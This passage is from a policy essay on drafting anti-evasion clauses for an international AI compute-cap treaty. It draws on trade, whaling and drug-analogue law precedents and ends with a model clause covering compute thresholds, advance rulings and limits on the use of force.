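International judges can deal with evasion when they have jurisdiction. The World Trade Organization's agreement on agriculture forbids governments to use export subsidies in a way that results in "circumvention" of their promises to limit such subsidies. In 2000, the organization's Appellate Body found that the United States had breached this clause by giving tax breaks to exporters who sold through offshore subsidiaries. The clause depends on a measure's result, so the judges did not have to establish why Congress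 had passed it. The clause is a better precedent than the principal purpose test in tax treaties, because one government used it to win a case against another.

A whaling dispute is even closer to the divided run, because the accused government denied the real nature of its project. An international convention allowed countries to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan killed thousands in the Antarctic under that exception. Australia sued at the ICJ in 2010. In 2014, the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the programme was not for scientific research, because its design and scale were not reasonable for its stated aims. The judges did not need to decide whether Japanese officials were lying. A court could similarly ask whether the two training runs make sense as independent projects, and the managers would have trouble explaining why each company needed the other's half.

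But the whaling case took almost four years, and Japan began a new research programme the year after the judgment. The trade dispute took even longer, because Congress replaced the tax break with a similar one and did not repeal the replacement until 2004, after the European Union had imposed tariffs. Courts can order temporary measures much sooner. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Ukraine filed its case, the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, but Russia ignored the order. A court could act as quickly to forbid the two hosts to let anyone merge the halves, but the agency would have to hold the checkpoints or control the machines to ensure that the hosts obeyed.

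## What vagueness costs and how drafting can limit it

Whoever decides whether the divided run was one project or two will need time, evidence and money to do so. Lawyers and economists who ask when a vague clause is worth that expense usually start with Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules typically cost more to write, because drafters must study the conduct and settle its treatment in advance. Standards typically cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply must work out what the standard requires, and a judge must work it out again afterwards. The balance therefore depends on how often a case recurs. If W is the cost of writing each kind of law and A the cost of applying it to one case, a rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

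n = (W_rule − W_standard) / (A_standard − A_rule)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detailed capability rule takes 50 staff-years to write and 0.1 staff-years per case to apply, while a general standard takes 5 staff-years to write and 1 per case to apply. The rule takes less work overall if there are more than 50 cases. For 20 cases, the rule takes 52 staff-years and the standard 25, but for 1,000 cases, the rule takes 150 and the standard 1,005.

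Under a treaty that caps training at 10^24 FLOP, a standard makes more sense for unusual methods and projects close to the cap than for all permitted work. Standards seem to suit frontier training because few developers do it, each project is large enough to justify an expensive hearing, and nobody can write a precise rule for a method that doesn't exist yet. But the cap bans those large projects, and the work that continues under it is cheaper and more common. At the rough 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run at the cap costs $700,000 and a run of 10^22 FLOP costs $7,000, which is less than many law firms would charge for an opinion on its legality. Applying a standard to all of this work would be expensive in the way Kaplow describes.

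Kaplow also notes that people follow a law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A standard gets much of its content only when a judge applies it, and by then copies of a model may have spread.

### What governments and developers would pay

Some developers would abandon lawful work. Suppose the company behind the efficient run expects to earn $700,000 from a model that costs $560,000 to train. If it sees a 20% chance that an agency will ban the finished model, its expected profit is 0.8 × $700,000 − $560,000, which is zero. It will probably drop the project, even though the agency was likely to allow the model.

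*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives an American example. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to treat its newest models as export-controlled. The letter was so vague that it was unclear whether the controls covered the models, their use or both, and Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. A clear order might have had the same result, but it might also have let the company keep serving some customers.

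Vague clauses also make it easier to accuse rivals and spare allies. If two countries each host a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and an accuser complains about only one, anyone can see the double standard by comparing the numbers. If the complaint is that a project "materially advances" towards superintelligence, the accuser can nearly always find some difference between the two projects. Published decisions would help, but the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lets its agency share information about a declared run only after finding a violation. Other developers would never learn about the projects the agency had cleared, so they could not cite those projects in their own defence.

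Arguments over a vague clause can weaken the clear parts of a treaty. The same draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changes the limit. If governments use 15 of them to investigate whether efficient models count as evasion, five remain for hidden chips, which inspectors can find and count. A government that feels unfairly accused may also cooperate less with routine monitoring or respond with accusations of its own, as the Soviet Union did under the ABM Treaty.

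### How a disputed definition could lead to an attack

The most serious risk of vague terms is escalation. Article XII of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft lets any party with "credible evidence" of an ASI project, whether under way or imminent, take Protective Actions, up to military strikes. The article covers breaches of both the training limits and the research restrictions in Article VIII, and it applies even to countries that never joined the treaty.

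The research restrictions are the more worrying trigger. The head of the agency can change their boundaries immediately, just like the compute thresholds. The agency could therefore ban a project on more efficient training a week after a laboratory lawfully started it. The laboratory's government might argue that the new wording does not cover the project, while a rival government claims that the laboratory is seeking ASI. The draft presumes that aim only for unauthorised work that violates the limits in Article IV, so the rival would need evidence. But it would judge for itself whether the evidence was credible, and it might accept a few boastful internal messages.

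The draft contains several safeguards:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, the acting state must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The acting state must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government.
- It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, either at the start or as soon as security permits.
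- It must stop if the agency certifies that the activity has ceased, if the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or if the acting state itself concludes that the threat has receded.
- The council reviews every action afterwards and can respond to misuse, for example by calling for sanctions.

The authors acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. They made it explicit because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and think a clear threat deters better. Writing it down also let them set limits on its use. They add that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires. They set short deadlines for disputes in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling.

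These are good reasons to put limits on force in writing, but they do not justify attaching force to vague provisions. A threat of force deters governments only if they know what would trigger it. A government knows whether it is hiding 10,000 chips, but it may not know whether a rival will regard a piece of research as a step towards ASI. Evidence from a capability test may also be weak. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored runs, only about 27% of the flagged runs had exceeded the line, so a state that attacked because of a flag would usually hit an innocent project.

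The safeguards also let the attacker decide whether there is an emergency that excuses it from trying sanctions first. The target must not retaliate against a "measured" action, even before the council has decided whether the action was justified. The draft bases these rules on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disagreed about how far it permits earlier action. Training a model is far from an armed attack, however dangerous the model might be.

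### The argument that only one side would comply

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China would sign a treaty intending to cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. China is also behind in models and chips, so a treaty that slowed everyone down would help it catch up. They also consider verification practically impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see.

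For precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They recommend that the United States deny China advanced chips, cloud computing and expertise, and develop AI as quickly as possible.

The phishing example is a strong objection to a ban by purpose, but a weaker one to a compute cap, because it concerns how someone uses a finished model. The notes to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft argue that it is much easier for inspectors to tell whether someone is training a new model than what an existing one is doing. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. Inspectors could also require network cables that are too slow for training but adequate for running models, at least with 2025 methods. The notes concede that research is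 harder to police, since a few people working on a new kind of AI might need only ordinary computers.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative is also in some tension with their claim that computing time and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They want strict controls on cloud access and on chips already abroad, which require someone to know where the chips are and who is using them. Their own examples show how difficult this is, including a case in Singapore where prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips. They could fairly reply that the United States needs China's consent to inspect a Chinese data centre, but not to refuse to sell a chip.

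The evidence cited about China's likely conduct comes mostly from trade and technology policy, so it doesn't show how China would behave under a treaty with inspectors at its data centres and a shared fear of where AI development could lead. But the argument about unequal compliance is more persuasive for vague clauses than for clear ones. Lawyers at American companies would probably interpret a broad backstop cautiously, while a government that controls its own courts could interpret it however it liked. A numerical threshold such as 10^24 FLOP leaves much less room for differing interpretations. Even supporters of a treaty therefore have reason to keep the backstop narrow and let an outside body apply it.

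### Britain's ban on drugs by effect

Drug law offers direct evidence of how catch-all clauses perform, because Britain and the United States have both used them to back up lists of named drugs. The British clause, in the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, resembles a capability backstop. It bans the supply of any non-exempt substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament wanted to stop sellers from responding to each ban with a slightly different chemical, which shops then sold openly as a "legal high".

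Taken alone, that definition would ban coffee. The Act therefore exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, as well as activities such as healthcare and research. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), officials knew of no exempt trade or activity that the Act had harmed, and the government had not needed to amend the list of exemptions. This suggests that a very broad ban need not discourage much lawful work if drafters can name most of that work in advance.

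The definition also survived its early court challenges. Sellers of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, argued that it was exempt as a medicine. In *R v Chapman* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that canisters made and supplied for recreational use were not medicinal products. In *R v Rochester* (2018), it held that the gas is capable of producing a psychoactive effect. Lower courts rejected arguments that laboratory tests could not prove such an effect for synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis. But these tests are a practical burden. Prosecutors need a forensic match between the seized drug and a reference sample, and a new compound needs laboratory testing first. Inspectors would similarly need reference models and capability tests under an equivalence clause.

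Open sales largely stopped. Within six months, police had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold these drugs and had shut 31 specialist shops. Use among adults fell considerably. The Home Office thought the Act was probably a large part of the reason, although a nationwide ban leaves no comparison group. But street dealers took over much of the trade, new substances kept appearing, and use in prisons remained widespread. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, which campaigns for drug law reform, called the same findings an admission of extensive failure.

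Both assessments are defensible because the Act did much more to stop visible sellers than hidden ones. That may be a reasonable result for public health, where every reduction in use helps, but it is less reassuring for a treaty against superintelligence, which one hidden project could defeat.

Later figures are also mixed. *Drug misuse in England and Wales* (2025), from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), estimated that the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the previous year fell from 0.5% to 0.3% in the year to March 2025. The survey leaves out prisoners and homeless people, among whom use has been especially high. Deaths hardly changed, with 308 registered in 2025 and 312 in 2024, according to the ONS, but those involving synthetic cannabinoids rose from 44 to a record 95. These figures are a poor measure of the Act because the government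 has moved many of the drugs to the older list, which carries heavier penalties. It moved another generation of synthetic cannabinoids in December 2016, 29 other drugs in June 2017 and nitrous oxide in November 2023. The general ban covered the drugs while officials decided whether to list them, much as Canada's GAAR covered tax schemes before Parliament passed specific rules.

### America's ban on similar drugs

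The US Analogue Act of 1986 works more like an equivalence clause. It covers a substance intended for human consumption if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in either of the two strictest federal categories and its effect is similar or stronger. A seller's claim or intention that it will have such an effect can also satisfy the effect condition. The Act doesn't define "substantially similar".

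In 2011, police in Virginia investigated Stephen McFadden, who supplied a video store with powders called "bath salts". He had compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but often labelled them "not for human consumption", a phrase borrowed from the Act. A jury convicted him on nine counts. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's judgment because the trial judge had not told the jury everything that prosecutors had to prove about McFadden's knowledge. They had to show either that he knew the law controlled the substance or that he knew the features that made it an analogue.

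McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the court required knowledge of those features in every case. The court answered that the statute was unambiguous, and that a requirement of knowledge in any case reduces vagueness and limits prosecutors' discretion. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but wanted more protection for defendants who know a drug's name without knowing its legal status. To show how easily this can happen, Roberts asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

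A treaty could require similar knowledge before punishing anyone. The hospital supplier would then not be punished for a capability it neither intended nor knew about. But the requirement should not apply to an order to pause or surrender a system, because a model can be just as dangerous when its developer is innocent.

The United States later adopted a more precise definition for relatives of the opioid fentanyl. A temporary ban on the whole class began in February 2018 and became permanent in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) put the class in the strictest category. The statute defines the class by chemical criteria. The attorney general may publish a list of substances that meet them, but unlisted substances that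 meet them are also covered, according to *HALT Fentanyl Act explained* (2025). A chemist can check these criteria, so a jury doesn't have to decide whether two drugs are similar enough. The drawback is that the ban applies regardless of potency, and some of the substances it covers are weaker than fentanyl, according to Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law*.

An AI treaty could do the same after some experience with a general clause. If inspectors repeatedly found that one method of combining models produced systems above the capability line, the parties could ban the method entirely. The ban would stop some harmless systems, but inspectors could apply it without testing each system.

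### What each drafting remedy gives up

A safe harbour helps the most developers, because they can rely on it without asking anyone. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft already leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP free of oversight. But a safe harbour also protects projects designed to fit within it, and, like the cap, it allows more capable systems as methods improve. An expiry date would force the parties to reconsider the threshold, but would give developers with long projects less certainty.

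Advance rulings suit projects that fall outside the safe harbour. If the company that faced a 20% chance of a ban could pay $20,000 for a ruling before training, it would lose only that fee if the agency refused. Its expected profit would rise from zero to $92,000, but it would have to wait and reveal its methods. The agency would need enough staff to answer quickly. It could also become too cautious, since officials would face more criticism for approving a dangerous system than for blocking a useful one. The website draft treats 30 days of silence as approval, but this rule offers little certainty because the agency can extend the period without limit.

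An agency could also publish examples of lawful and unlawful conduct. Drafters should say that the list is illustrative, as Congress did for fentanyl. Even then, developers and inspectors would focus mostly on the listed examples, and each example of lawful conduct would show an evader what to imitate.

Presumptions save inspectors from proving what only the developer knows. If two runs start from the same unpublished parameters, it is reasonable to treat them as one project unless the managers show otherwise. The Supreme Court similarly noted in *McFadden* that a seller's concealment and evasive behaviour can be evidence of what the seller knew. But a presumption also burdens honest developers with poor records, some of whom could defend themselves only by disclosing trade secrets. It should therefore depend on a few unusual facts.

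Independent experts can prevent weak accusations from becoming diplomatic disputes, as Britain's GAAR panel can in tax cases. But their advice takes time and may overlook practical consequences. In December 2016, Britain's drug advisers recommended a temporary order against a synthetic opioid called U-47,700 and several sedatives. The minister refused because moving the drugs from the 2016 Act to a temporary order would have made it legal to possess them in prison. The advisers revised their recommendation in February, and permanent controls followed in June. They had time to do this because the 2016 Act covered the drugs throughout. An AI panel would need a similar interim measure, such as a pause in training.

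The last remedy is to punish a breach of the vague clause less severely than a breach of the cap. Britain's 2016 Act has lower maximum penalties than the older drug law, and it also provides for warning notices and court orders. This reduces the harm that mistakes do to innocent people, but it can weaken deterrence. The Home Office suggested that chemists may still be inventing new drugs partly to escape the older law's higher penalties.

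The British Act partly solves this problem by making it a crime to disobey a court order. Someone who was unsure what the Act required will know once they receive the order. By March 2018, courts had issued no such orders and police forces had reported only nine warning notices, so there is little evidence of how well this approach works. It still seems right for a treaty, because a developer that misjudged a vague standard would get an instruction to stop, and only disobedience would count as a serious breach.

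### A clause that combines them

The following text is an example for a treaty with a 10^24 FLOP cap. The Reference Level is the median score of models trained with about 10^24 FLOP in 2025, plus a margin for error. It was 1.25 in the earlier numerical example.

> 1. Parties shall not permit anyone (a) to complete or use a new AI system that scores at or above the Reference Level, whatever method or amount of compute produced it, or (b) to circumvent the compute cap by an arrangement that complies with its wording.
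> 2. Paragraph 1(b) covers, among other arrangements, dividing one project into several declared runs. It does not cover real savings in compute.
> 3. Paragraph 1(a) does not apply to a system that uses less than 10^21 FLOP on any one task, if each model in it predates this Treaty or took less than 10^21 FLOP to train. This exemption lapses after two years unless the Parties renew it.
> 4. On request, the Agency shall rule within 21 days on whether a planned project complies. It may withdraw an approval only if the developer's account was false or a test shows that the system has reached the Reference Level.
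> 5. Runs that share unpublished data or starting parameters count as one project unless their developers show that the projects are independent.
> 6. The Agency may order a pause of up to 14 days. Within that time, a panel of seven independent experts shall decide, by at least five votes, whether there is a breach of paragraph 1.
> 7. If the panel finds a breach, the Agency may order the developer to stop, to keep models separate or to place a system in the Agency's custody. No Party may use force on the basis of paragraph 1. Disobeying an order under this Article is a breach of the compute cap.

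Paragraph 3 protects ordinary products built on existing models. A chatbot uses far less than 10^21 FLOP of computation to answer a question. Sixteen H100s would need more than 17 hours to perform 10^21 FLOP, even at their full rated speed. The exemption does not apply to paragraph 1(b), because a developer could otherwise escape the cap by dividing a large project into many tiny runs.

The last sentence of paragraph 7 could still lead to the use of force under a treaty with an article like MIRI's. But the accuser would have to show that a developer had ignored a written order, which is much easier to check than whether a project was approaching ASI. A government that feared an immediate catastrophe might think even this too slow and act anyway.

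The company behind the efficient run would ask for a ruling before training. If the Agency trusted a forecast that the model would score 1.47, it would refuse, and the company would lose only its application costs. If the forecast wrongly put the model below 1.25, the Agency would approve the run and test the model during training. By the earlier formula, the model would cross the threshold after about 27% of its training, and stopping there would cost the company roughly $150,000 in computing instead of the full $560,000. Paragraph 2 would also protect the company from being accused of evading the cap. The clause would still block a useful product, as would any equivalence clause with this threshold.

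The divided run's shared data and starting parameters would trigger the presumption in paragraph 5. If the managers said that privacy law had forced them to use two countries, they would have to show that each half made sense without the other. The combined 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the cap, so the panel would not need a capability score, and the Agency could order the developers to stop or to keep the halves apart. Mild consequences are hardest to defend here, because the computing costs about $1.3 million and managers who expect to lose no more than that may take the chance. A drafter could reserve the milder treatment for projects whose developers disclosed the connection, just as Canada's tax penalty spares people who report their schemes.

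The system assembled from existing models would fall outside the exemption because it spends so much computation on each task. Paragraph 1(a) would cover it if it scored 1.25 or more when tested with the running time its developer planned to use. The developer could try to present one long task as many short ones, and the panel would have to decide whether they belonged together. The Agency would also have to find out that the system existed, since the developer declares no training run and might not ask for a ruling.

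The hospital supplier would probably receive approval, because the forecast for a medical model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be well below the line. Once a general test showed that the model was above the line, the Agency could withdraw that approval and take custody of the model. The supplier would face no penalty, because it would have broken no order. Hospitals might be able to keep using the model on machines that the Agency controlled, but anyone who had copied it before the test could still run it elsewhere.
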